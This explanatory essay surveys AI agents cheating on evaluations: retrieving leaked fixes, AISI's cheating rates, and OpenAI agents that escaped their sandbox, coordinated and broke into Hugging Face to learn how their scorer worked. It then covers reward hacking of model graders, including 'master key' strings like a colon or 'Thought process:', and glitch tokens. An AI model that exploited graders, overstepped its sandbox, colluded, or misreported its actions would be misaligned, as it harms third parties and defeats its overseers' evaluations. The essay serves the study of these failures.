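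These counts depend on a broad definition that treats listing a machine's installed libraries as critical, though an honest programmer might do this to find out what the code can use. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. On a Linux task, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmarks often copy a project and restore it to an earlier version, and that the fix might still be there. It searched the project's history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to planning a repair.

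Gui calls this a shortcut learned in training on tasks that leaked their answers, and not a sign of intelligence. The developers' reports support the training explanation better than Gui's experiment does, because Gui did not observe any training. A model could also have learned where to look by reading about these leaks, which programmers have discussed publicly since 2025. Gui's claim that the behaviour is not a sign of intelligence seems too strong, because recovering a discarded snapshot takes specialised knowledge, and a model can carry out a habit learned in training intelligently.

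The study is small, with one author, a custom harness, no models from OpenAI or Qwen, and no human comparison group. Gui mentions no instruction against looking for later versions, so the searches may not have broken any rule the models were given.

Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious in these tests, but it did on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Jain, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that in an audit of the model at its most intensive setting, 63% of its successful repairs used a fix it had retrieved instead of working it out. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access. An earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and searched online for the encoded answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

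### What evaluators count as cheating

In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched its old records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it was built. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent obtains the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits flaws in the scoring. According to NIST's *Background* to the study, what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model knew it was doing anything wrong.

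Agents rarely succeeded by looking up the answer. They did so in at least 0.3% of the records from a set of hacking exercises and 0.1% of those from a set of software repairs. Attempts at cheating of all kinds were much more common, according to CAISI. Every model tested on the hacking exercises tried at least once to guess the secret answer, but none succeeded. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a published repair after saying it wanted to see it for "a lesson".

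The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher rates of cheating in July 2026. In its tests, an agent has to hack into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the exercise or breaks an explicit rule to get the flag. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used another model to count the cases, and it may have missed some. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

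Some agents searched the web for solutions, while others attacked machines that were not part of the exercise. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Constantin takes this as a refusal to admit wrongdoing. AISI is more cautious, because models often acknowledged the action but called it permitted, and some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' reasoning during the task often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

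### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a public set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards but intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got onto the internet anyway, found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

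Early reports described the incident as a theft of answers. Fortune (2026) reported on 21 July that the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the test solutions, and according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models reached the database where the solutions were stored. In August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a fuller account that describes a stranger motive. Their staff had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

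According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise within hours of finding one another. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flag was obtained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

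About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. A second Fortune (2026) article reports that the models also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

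OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, and found evidence three days later that its agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company isolated the model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

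OpenAI traces the behavior partly to training. It later found that training had rewarded agents for searching their environment for hidden files and scoring code, and that they did so more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model. Hard exercises made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those 198 may be impossible. This group made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on reasoning were responsible for most of the attack.

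The outside investigators agree about the impossible exercises, but their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. Their account of the motive still seems sound, because the agents they were investigating stated it openly in their reasoning many times.

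The agents were motivated by more than a high score. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but could teach the others something useful. METR found that agents knew the attack was out of scope and joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent stopped because Hugging Face was not part of its task, but it carried on after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. People in groups have behaved in all of these ways.

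AISI had a similar incident in the same month as OpenAI. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with open internet access. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Faulty instructions had made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

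### What an employee would have done

An engineer with a bug to fix in Linux would first check whether somebody had already fixed it, and a manager would be annoyed if they spent two days rewriting a published fix. Companies often run old versions of software with bugs that the maintainers fixed long ago. CAISI's objection that an engineer in the real world can't look ahead to see how someone else solved the same problem is therefore true only of new bugs. Much of the searching that Gui and CAISI recorded is misconduct only under the rules of a test, which the agent may not have known.

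Employees cheat on tests too, even unimportant ones. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its auditors had shared answers to internal training tests, and some had altered the web address of a test to lower the pass mark. Senior staff had also used the audit regulator's confidential information about which of the firm's audits it planned to inspect. The agents were looking for quite similar information from Hugging Face, about how the examiner would judge them.

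The inspections mattered to KPMG's reputation, however, and changing a number in a web address takes a few seconds. The Hugging Face attack took days, and it is hard to think of an employee who would do anything like it for a practice exercise. A security tester who broke into another company's servers would risk dismissal, prosecution and the end of their career, with no bonus, promotion or certificate to gain. Long before then, most people would have asked the person running the exercise how it was scored, or reported that it couldn't be solved.

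The way agents learn helps explain their missing sense of proportion. Unless developers add a penalty, an answer worked out over an hour and one taken from somebody else's server both score 1, regardless of any harm the agent did along the way. The agents risked nothing that an employee would recognise as a loss. OpenAI did isolate the main model afterwards, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents considered this possibility when deciding what to do.

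OpenAI arguably had better warnings than most employers get before a fraud. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know what this meant. The signs were in the logs, so a manager watching for money trouble or a change of mood would have missed them. AISI's results suggest that asking the models would not have been a reliable way to find out.

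It is uncertain whether an instruction would have stopped the attack, because OpenAI has not published the prompt it used. Several agents recognised on their own that the attack was unauthorised, but continued. In later tests, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and harness, though it is unclear how much of that drop came from the instructions alone. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Few employers would think to give it in writing to a human security tester either.

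## Producing whatever an automated grader happens to favour

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their scorer worked so that they could score well. A model can also come to score well without learning anything about its grader. If a grader gives slightly higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, such as a stock phrase, training on those scores makes that feature more common.

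### How one model grades another

No simple script can score a letter to a customer or a piece of medical advice. Even in mathematics, a script may reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in an unusual form. Developers therefore often have a second language model do the grading. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements: the grader scores a single answer, picks the better of two, or ranks a longer list.

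Software gives the grader a prompt with the question, the answer and instructions for judging it. The prompt may also include a correct answer for comparison, or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The grader might reply with "YES" or a number out of ten, and the software turns that reply into a training score.

When a grader has to answer YES or NO, it calculates how probable each word is as the next token, and the more probable word becomes the verdict. Anything in the answer being graded that shifts those probabilities can change the verdict, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

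Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything other than quality that raises the score, such as length, flattery or self-praise. In ordinary training, developers see only the total score, so a rise may mean that the answers are getting better or only that they contain more of what the grader favours.

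### Why a small preference grows

Developers usually want a model to score higher without losing what it learned earlier. A standard way to get both is to train the model to maximise

average score − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away, so a small β lets the model change a lot to gain a slightly higher score.

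The best solution to this problem has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Take one question, and write p₀(y) for the old probability of an answer y, p(y) for the new one and R(y) for its score. Training tries to maximise the sum, over all possible answers, of

p(y) × R(y) − β × p(y) × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to p(y) is the same for every answer:

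R(y) − β × (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for p(y) shows that the new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the score:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a certain phrase, and that the grader scores them 0.1 higher than otherwise identical answers. If β is 0.05, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The odds go from 1:99 to about 7.4:99, so the phrase now appears in about 7% of answers. Halving β squares the factor to about 55, and the phrase appears in 36% of answers. These increases are the same whether or not the phrase makes an answer better.

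Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If a share s of the old model's answers has the feature, training changes that share by

s × (1 − s) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) among answers with the feature, m₀ is the average among answers without it, and Z is the average among all answers. In the example, if m₀ is 1, then m₁ is 7.39 and Z is 1.064, so the share of answers with the feature rises by 5.9 percentage points, from 1% to about 7%.

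The formula only compares averages, so the grader doesn't have to respond to the feature itself. If answers with the phrase tend to be livelier, and the grader rewards liveliness, the phrase becomes more common too. Because of the factor s × (1 − s), a habit that appears in about half of the old model's answers can change the most.

Selection has a similar effect without any training. If a firm generates many answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the answers it keeps will contain more of whatever goes along with high scores.

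A real training run only approximates the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the model cannot reach the ideal distribution, training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring answers. In the worst cases, a model gives nearly the same answer to everything.

### Graders with a known preference

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately biased the grading to study this mechanism. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. An ordinary grader scored each answer, and a second grader added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, open self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately so they could see when it diverged from the total.

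The model adopted the feature in six of the eight runs, while the ordinary score stalled or fell. It started doing so between steps 68 and 478 of training, and tended to start sooner when good answers early in training already contained the feature, as the formula predicts.

Training with the bonus for self-praise could also leave the model worse than it was before. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary grader alone, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. These bonuses were large, since the researchers counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the process works than of how much harm a typical grader does.

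Ordinary graders can produce the same pattern. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case where a grader with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a particular medical fact, so longer answers with more claims met more of the criteria. Model graders often favour long answers, so the preference for the original model among graders without the rubric is stronger evidence that its answers were better.

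The study behind this case, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), also cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the graders. *OPD Before RL* (2026) also found that some answers scored well partly because they included claims that they were correct or met the rubric. When the researchers regraded answers containing such claims, telling the grader to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

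*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a simple partial remedy. At each training step, the software leaves out a random part of the rubric, so that no fixed set of criteria is always worth exploiting. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best.

### Accepting a colon as a correct answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) describes a training run that went wrong. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 30,000 questions with known answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the correct answer and returned YES or NO. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

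The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:". Most of its other answers were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The grader judged about 90% of these responses correct.

To find out whether other graders had the same weakness, the researchers submitted ten empty or nearly empty strings, which they called "master keys", as complete answers to questions from five collections. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted four of these strings on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column gives the average acceptance rate for all ten strings across all five collections.

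| Grader | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 23.1% | 14.7% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 24.4% | 21.1% | 53.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
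| o1 | 17.2% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 37.3% | 6.0% |

The rates behind the averages vary widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder collection, but on none of those in a collection of general questions. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

Oddly, a large grader did worse than a small one from the same model family. The researchers suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. A tired human examiner could make the same mistake, but probably not when the submission is blank.

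They tested this idea by removing the question from the prompt, leaving the grader only the response and the correct answer to compare. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen grader's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation seems incomplete.

Asking graders to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote of five attempts, did not reliably help. On GSM8K, it raised the smaller Qwen grader's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%. A manager would normally expect a colleague's careful judgement to be better than a snap one.

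Training new graders on examples of the failure largely fixed the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained the graders on the combined set. The smaller grader, Master-RM 7B, accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It still agreed closely with human markers on real answers. None of the ten strings appeared in the added examples, so the graders had learned to reject more than the specific phrases they were trained on.

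*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, December 2025) tested how well the repair held by automating the search for short, ordinary strings that turn a grader's NO into a YES. When the strings were submitted as the whole answer, at least one fooled the repaired grader on roughly 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the collection. None fooled it when added to the end of a wrong solution. With unrepaired general-purpose graders, at least one string submitted alone worked on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and collection.

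These rates look worse than the earlier ones partly because they count a question if any string in a large pool fools the grader. The repair therefore works fairly well, though an extensive search can still find strings that defeat it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would find such weaknesses by itself. They trained a very small model on maths problems ten times with an unrepaired grader, without showing it any of their strings. In five of the runs, the grader accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. With a grader hardened using those strings, none of the ten runs reached that number. Across these runs and similar ones on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrong answers that the unrepaired grader accepted were empty. A larger model still exploited the grader, but less.

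### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This is the best-known case of an accidental preference, and it occurred in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked them to include the word. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming.

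The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option was "Nerdy", whose instructions described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

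The instructions partly account for this, since goblins suit a playful style. To explain the growth, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creatures.

That figure is the share of datasets in which answers mentioning creatures scored higher. OpenAI has not published how much higher they scored, so nobody outside the company can apply the formula to this case. The figure also does not prove that the grader responded to the word "goblin" itself. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in general, and training would make the word more common in either case.

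The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the Nerdy score only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so reinforcement learning on one kind can also change the other.

A feedback loop may have carried the habit from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI describes it in five steps:

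1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model becomes more likely to produce the word.

The earlier example shows how quickly such a loop could work. One round of training raised a phrase from 1% of answers to 7%, which multiplied its odds by 7.4. If the next model starts at 7% because it imitated those answers, and is trained with the same grader, the same increase in odds would bring the phrase to 36%. A third round would bring it to about 80%. The real process is less regular, since developers change their graders and filter their data.

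OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These findings fit the loop but don't show how much of the habit came from reused answers and how much spread directly during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the score that favoured creatures and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that banned mentions of goblins and several other creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the exception, which applies when a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to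 the user's query".

OpenAI's account is the only detailed one, and the company has not released the data. The account is still credible because it reflects poorly on OpenAI and outsiders could easily see the habit. Mentioning goblins in a chat does little harm, but the same process could spread a habit that is harder to notice, such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

### Eight benchmarks and a program that solved nothing

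Benchmarks are collections of tasks with automatic graders, and firms use them to decide which agent to buy. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could get high scores on major benchmarks without solving a single task. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the program scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of the eight benchmarks the team examined, about 98% on a seventh, and 73% on the last.

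The team built this program to exploit the graders. Its results show that the graders can be exploited, but not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them. The team could also study how each benchmark worked beforehand, so the program did not have to discover any weaknesses under normal test conditions.

In a paper published the following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the audit to ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine. The worst flaws were in the surrounding software. Often the agent worked in the same environment as the grader, or the grader trusted results that the agent could alter. Flaws that let an agent manipulate a model grader were among the milder ones.

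They also tried to repair the benchmarks, using one program to attack them and another to fix whatever the first had exploited. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10%, and on two of them to zero. Others, including the widely used SWE-bench Verified, remained open to new attacks after a first round of repairs. A firm that chooses an agent by its score on such a benchmark can't tell from the score alone whether the agent did the tasks or exploited the grader.

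### Flatterers and examination candidates

People also tailor what they say to whoever is judging it. Employees repeat the boss's opinions in meetings, and students learn which phrases an examiner likes. In 2020, pupils on the American online teaching platform Edgenuity found that its automatic marking checked for keywords. Some got full marks by adding a string of loosely related words that made no sense as prose to a short answer. The output of a model that has learned to fool its grader can be similarly nonsensical.

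The pupils, however, had worked out what the software looked for and could have explained why each word was there. A flatterer also has some idea of what the boss wants to hear, which is why a manager can often recognise flattery by asking whom it would please. A model can learn to produce what a grader favours without any such understanding, because training raises the probability of whatever happened to score well. The output "Thought process:" gives the grader that accepts it no information, and the model that produces it need not represent it as an answer, or even as a trick.

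Some of this behaviour looks more human, like ordinary flattery that a manager would know roughly when to expect. People who rate answers often prefer those that agree with them, and training a model on their ratings can make it more agreeable, even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues show that this happens when the ratings lead to higher scores for agreeing with the user than for correcting them.

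People also pick up habits without thinking about why. A teacher whose joke about goblins gets a laugh may soon tell it too often, and office jargon spreads among employees who never decided to use it. The goblin habit is therefore closer to human behaviour than the colon is. Still, most teachers would leave the joke out of a letter to a bereaved parent, and few offices would train new recruits on transcripts of their jargon.

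As with special-casing, an agent at work usually has nothing to gain or lose by these habits. An employee who submitted a colon as a finished report would also gain nothing, since any reader would reject it, but would risk ridicule and perhaps their job.

The score a manager would check also rises or stays high when something is wrong, so the warning signs are elsewhere. In the run that ended in "Thought Process:", the answers suddenly became shorter and the KL divergence jumped. OpenAI's goblins came to light through users' complaints and word counts, not through a drop in a test score. Reading a sample of the answers would have revealed either problem quickly, although a single goblin would have given a manager no reason to worry.

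An instruction can help once somebody has identified the habit. OpenAI added one to Codex for the goblins, though it gives no figures for the effect. Codex received the instruction in every session, whereas an employee would need to be told only once. Instructions to the grader are less dependable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues told the general-purpose graders to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, but many still accepted a colon as a solution.

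## Ordinary-looking words that a model cannot read

Some failures begin when text enters the model, before it starts on the task. A model asked to repeat a short string that a child could copy may return an unrelated word. This can happen when the string contains a glitch token, which is a token the model cannot handle normally. According to most explanations, the model cannot handle these tokens because they hardly appeared in its training data.

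### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives numbers instead of letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and passes on each token's position in that list. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the list reaches a chosen length, such as the 50,257 tokens of OpenAI's GPT-2.

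Suppose the sample contains "shut" six times, "hum" twice and "hut" once:

1. "h" and "u" occur together nine times, more than any other pair, so "hu" becomes a token.
2. "hu" and "t" now occur together seven times, so "hut" becomes a token.
3. "s" and "hut" occur together six times, so "shut" becomes a token.

The tokenizer keeps these merges as rules and applies them in the same order to new text. It turns "shut" into one token and "huts" into two, "hut" and "s". In most real vocabularies, a token can include the space before a word, so "hut" with a space in front is a different token from "hut" without one.

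For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. These numbers don't list the token's letters, so a model can learn that "hut" contains an h, a u and a t only from training text that happens to show it. A person can copy a word they have never seen before because they can see its letters on the page.

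Embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In many models, an input embedding gets a useful adjustment only when its token appears in the training text. At every other step, at most one thing happens to it. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step:

new embedding = (1 − ηλ) × old embedding

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00003 and a token does not appear for 100,000 steps, its embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length but remains random. When a user types that token, the model receives an embedding that carries no learned meaning.

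### Tokens that training left behind

A token common enough to enter the vocabulary can still be missing from the training text. One cause is that developers often build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, compared models that shared a vocabulary but not their training text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same text for both, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo 7B reused that vocabulary with different training text and had 178. These models differ in other ways, such as size, but the same thing happened with GPT-2's vocabulary. The larger GPT-2 model they tested had 67 such tokens, and GPT-J, which reused the vocabulary, had 200.

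Even when the two bodies of text match, byte-pair encoding can leave rarely used fragments in the vocabulary. In the example above, "hut" was added mainly as a step towards "shut". After "shut" gets its own token, the token "hut" appears only once in the sample.

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* finds the same pattern in a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. The token " practitioner" appears 9,942 times, while " practition" appears 13 times, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. GPT-2 mishandled "ortunately", which appears 14 times, but had no trouble with " volunte", which appears 34 times. A few dozen examples may have been enough for GPT-2 to handle a fragment correctly, although two fragments are too few to establish a threshold.

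### SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) made glitch tokens widely known in early 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins were sorting the embeddings of GPT models into clusters and looking for the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strange strings kept turning up, whatever the cluster was about. Many of them lay close to the average of all the embeddings. One of the strings was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front.

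When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". An older GPT-3 model gave more varied responses, including claims that it couldn't hear, spellings of unrelated words, and insults. Even with settings that should have produced the same response to the same prompt every time, it answered one token with "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half.

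Rumbelow and Watkins tested every token in the vocabulary and found 374 that ChatGPT had trouble repeating. They called about 133 of them "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused group included pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

As a partial explanation, they suggested that the tokenizer's developers had used raw web pages, including online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, while the model's training text was more carefully selected. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer seemed to have the problem, though other OpenAI models still did.

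Land and Bartolo turned the accidental discovery into a method. They first rank tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. In models that keep separate embeddings for input and output, a very short input embedding is the warning sign. In models that use the same embeddings for both, training pushes tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take the average embedding u of some tokens known to be unused, and measure how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

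distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

A distance near zero means that e points in nearly the same direction as the vectors of the unused tokens. The method then takes the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and tests each token with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. A token counts as confirmed if the model still gives it a probability below 1%.

On OLMo, whose training text is public, the ranking closely followed how often each token had appeared in that text. Testing nearly the whole vocabulary of 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 that the model could not read, while testing only the 993 top-ranked tokens confirmed 175, so the shortcut misses few. In most models, confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

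### How many there are now

Later models have the same problem. Willison (2025) described tests in which DeepSeek-V3 read the token " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked a later version of the same model to repeat "Azalera", and it returned "saysay". It also counted three letters in "Kapunoang".

The same model spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The fragment is most of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so the model seems to have learned roughly what it means without learning its letters. Similarly, when GPT-5 was asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it produced a word in Malayalam, an Indian language, that apparently means "people".

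*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models by asking them to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. It counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. By this definition, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451. These totals are high partly because language models are often bad at spelling and counting letters, even in words they otherwise handle well. The table shows how the totals fall when the definition drops the spelling and counting tests.

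| A glitch token is one that the model fails to ... | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repeat, spell or count | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| repeat or spell | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| repeat | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |

Even the count in the last row is far higher than the 556 tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size. The gap is wider for Llama 2 7B. Fan and colleagues found 4,743 tokens that the chat version failed to repeat, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20.

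The repetition test counts any output other than the exact token as a failure, even "physics" for "ysics". Land and Bartolo's stricter test counts a token only if the model gives it a near-zero probability, and it leaves out tokens that contain only part of a character. Probably a few hundred of Llama's tokens are close to unreadable, and several thousand more are merely unreliable.

Larger models seem to have fewer glitch tokens. On the broadest definition, Llama 3.1 70B has 15,878, over a quarter fewer than the 8B version, which has the same vocabulary.

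Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite weak evidence for both. Their evidence for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated text, which could have many causes. Their evidence for Claude is *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. The model often responded to this text by inventing messages from other people, including conversations about therapy and mental illness.

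Those are common words, so under-trained tokens are an unlikely cause. According to the post, the model treated the phrase as an unfinished prompt and continued it, as a model does in pre-training. Several readers reproduced the effect, some only in certain settings.

### Reading the same text in other pieces

The string "fortawesome" is associated with Font Awesome, a widely used library of icons for websites. Tang and colleagues give an example in which a model asked about "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts. The model had learned about the icon library, since it describes one when asked about "fort awesome", with a space.

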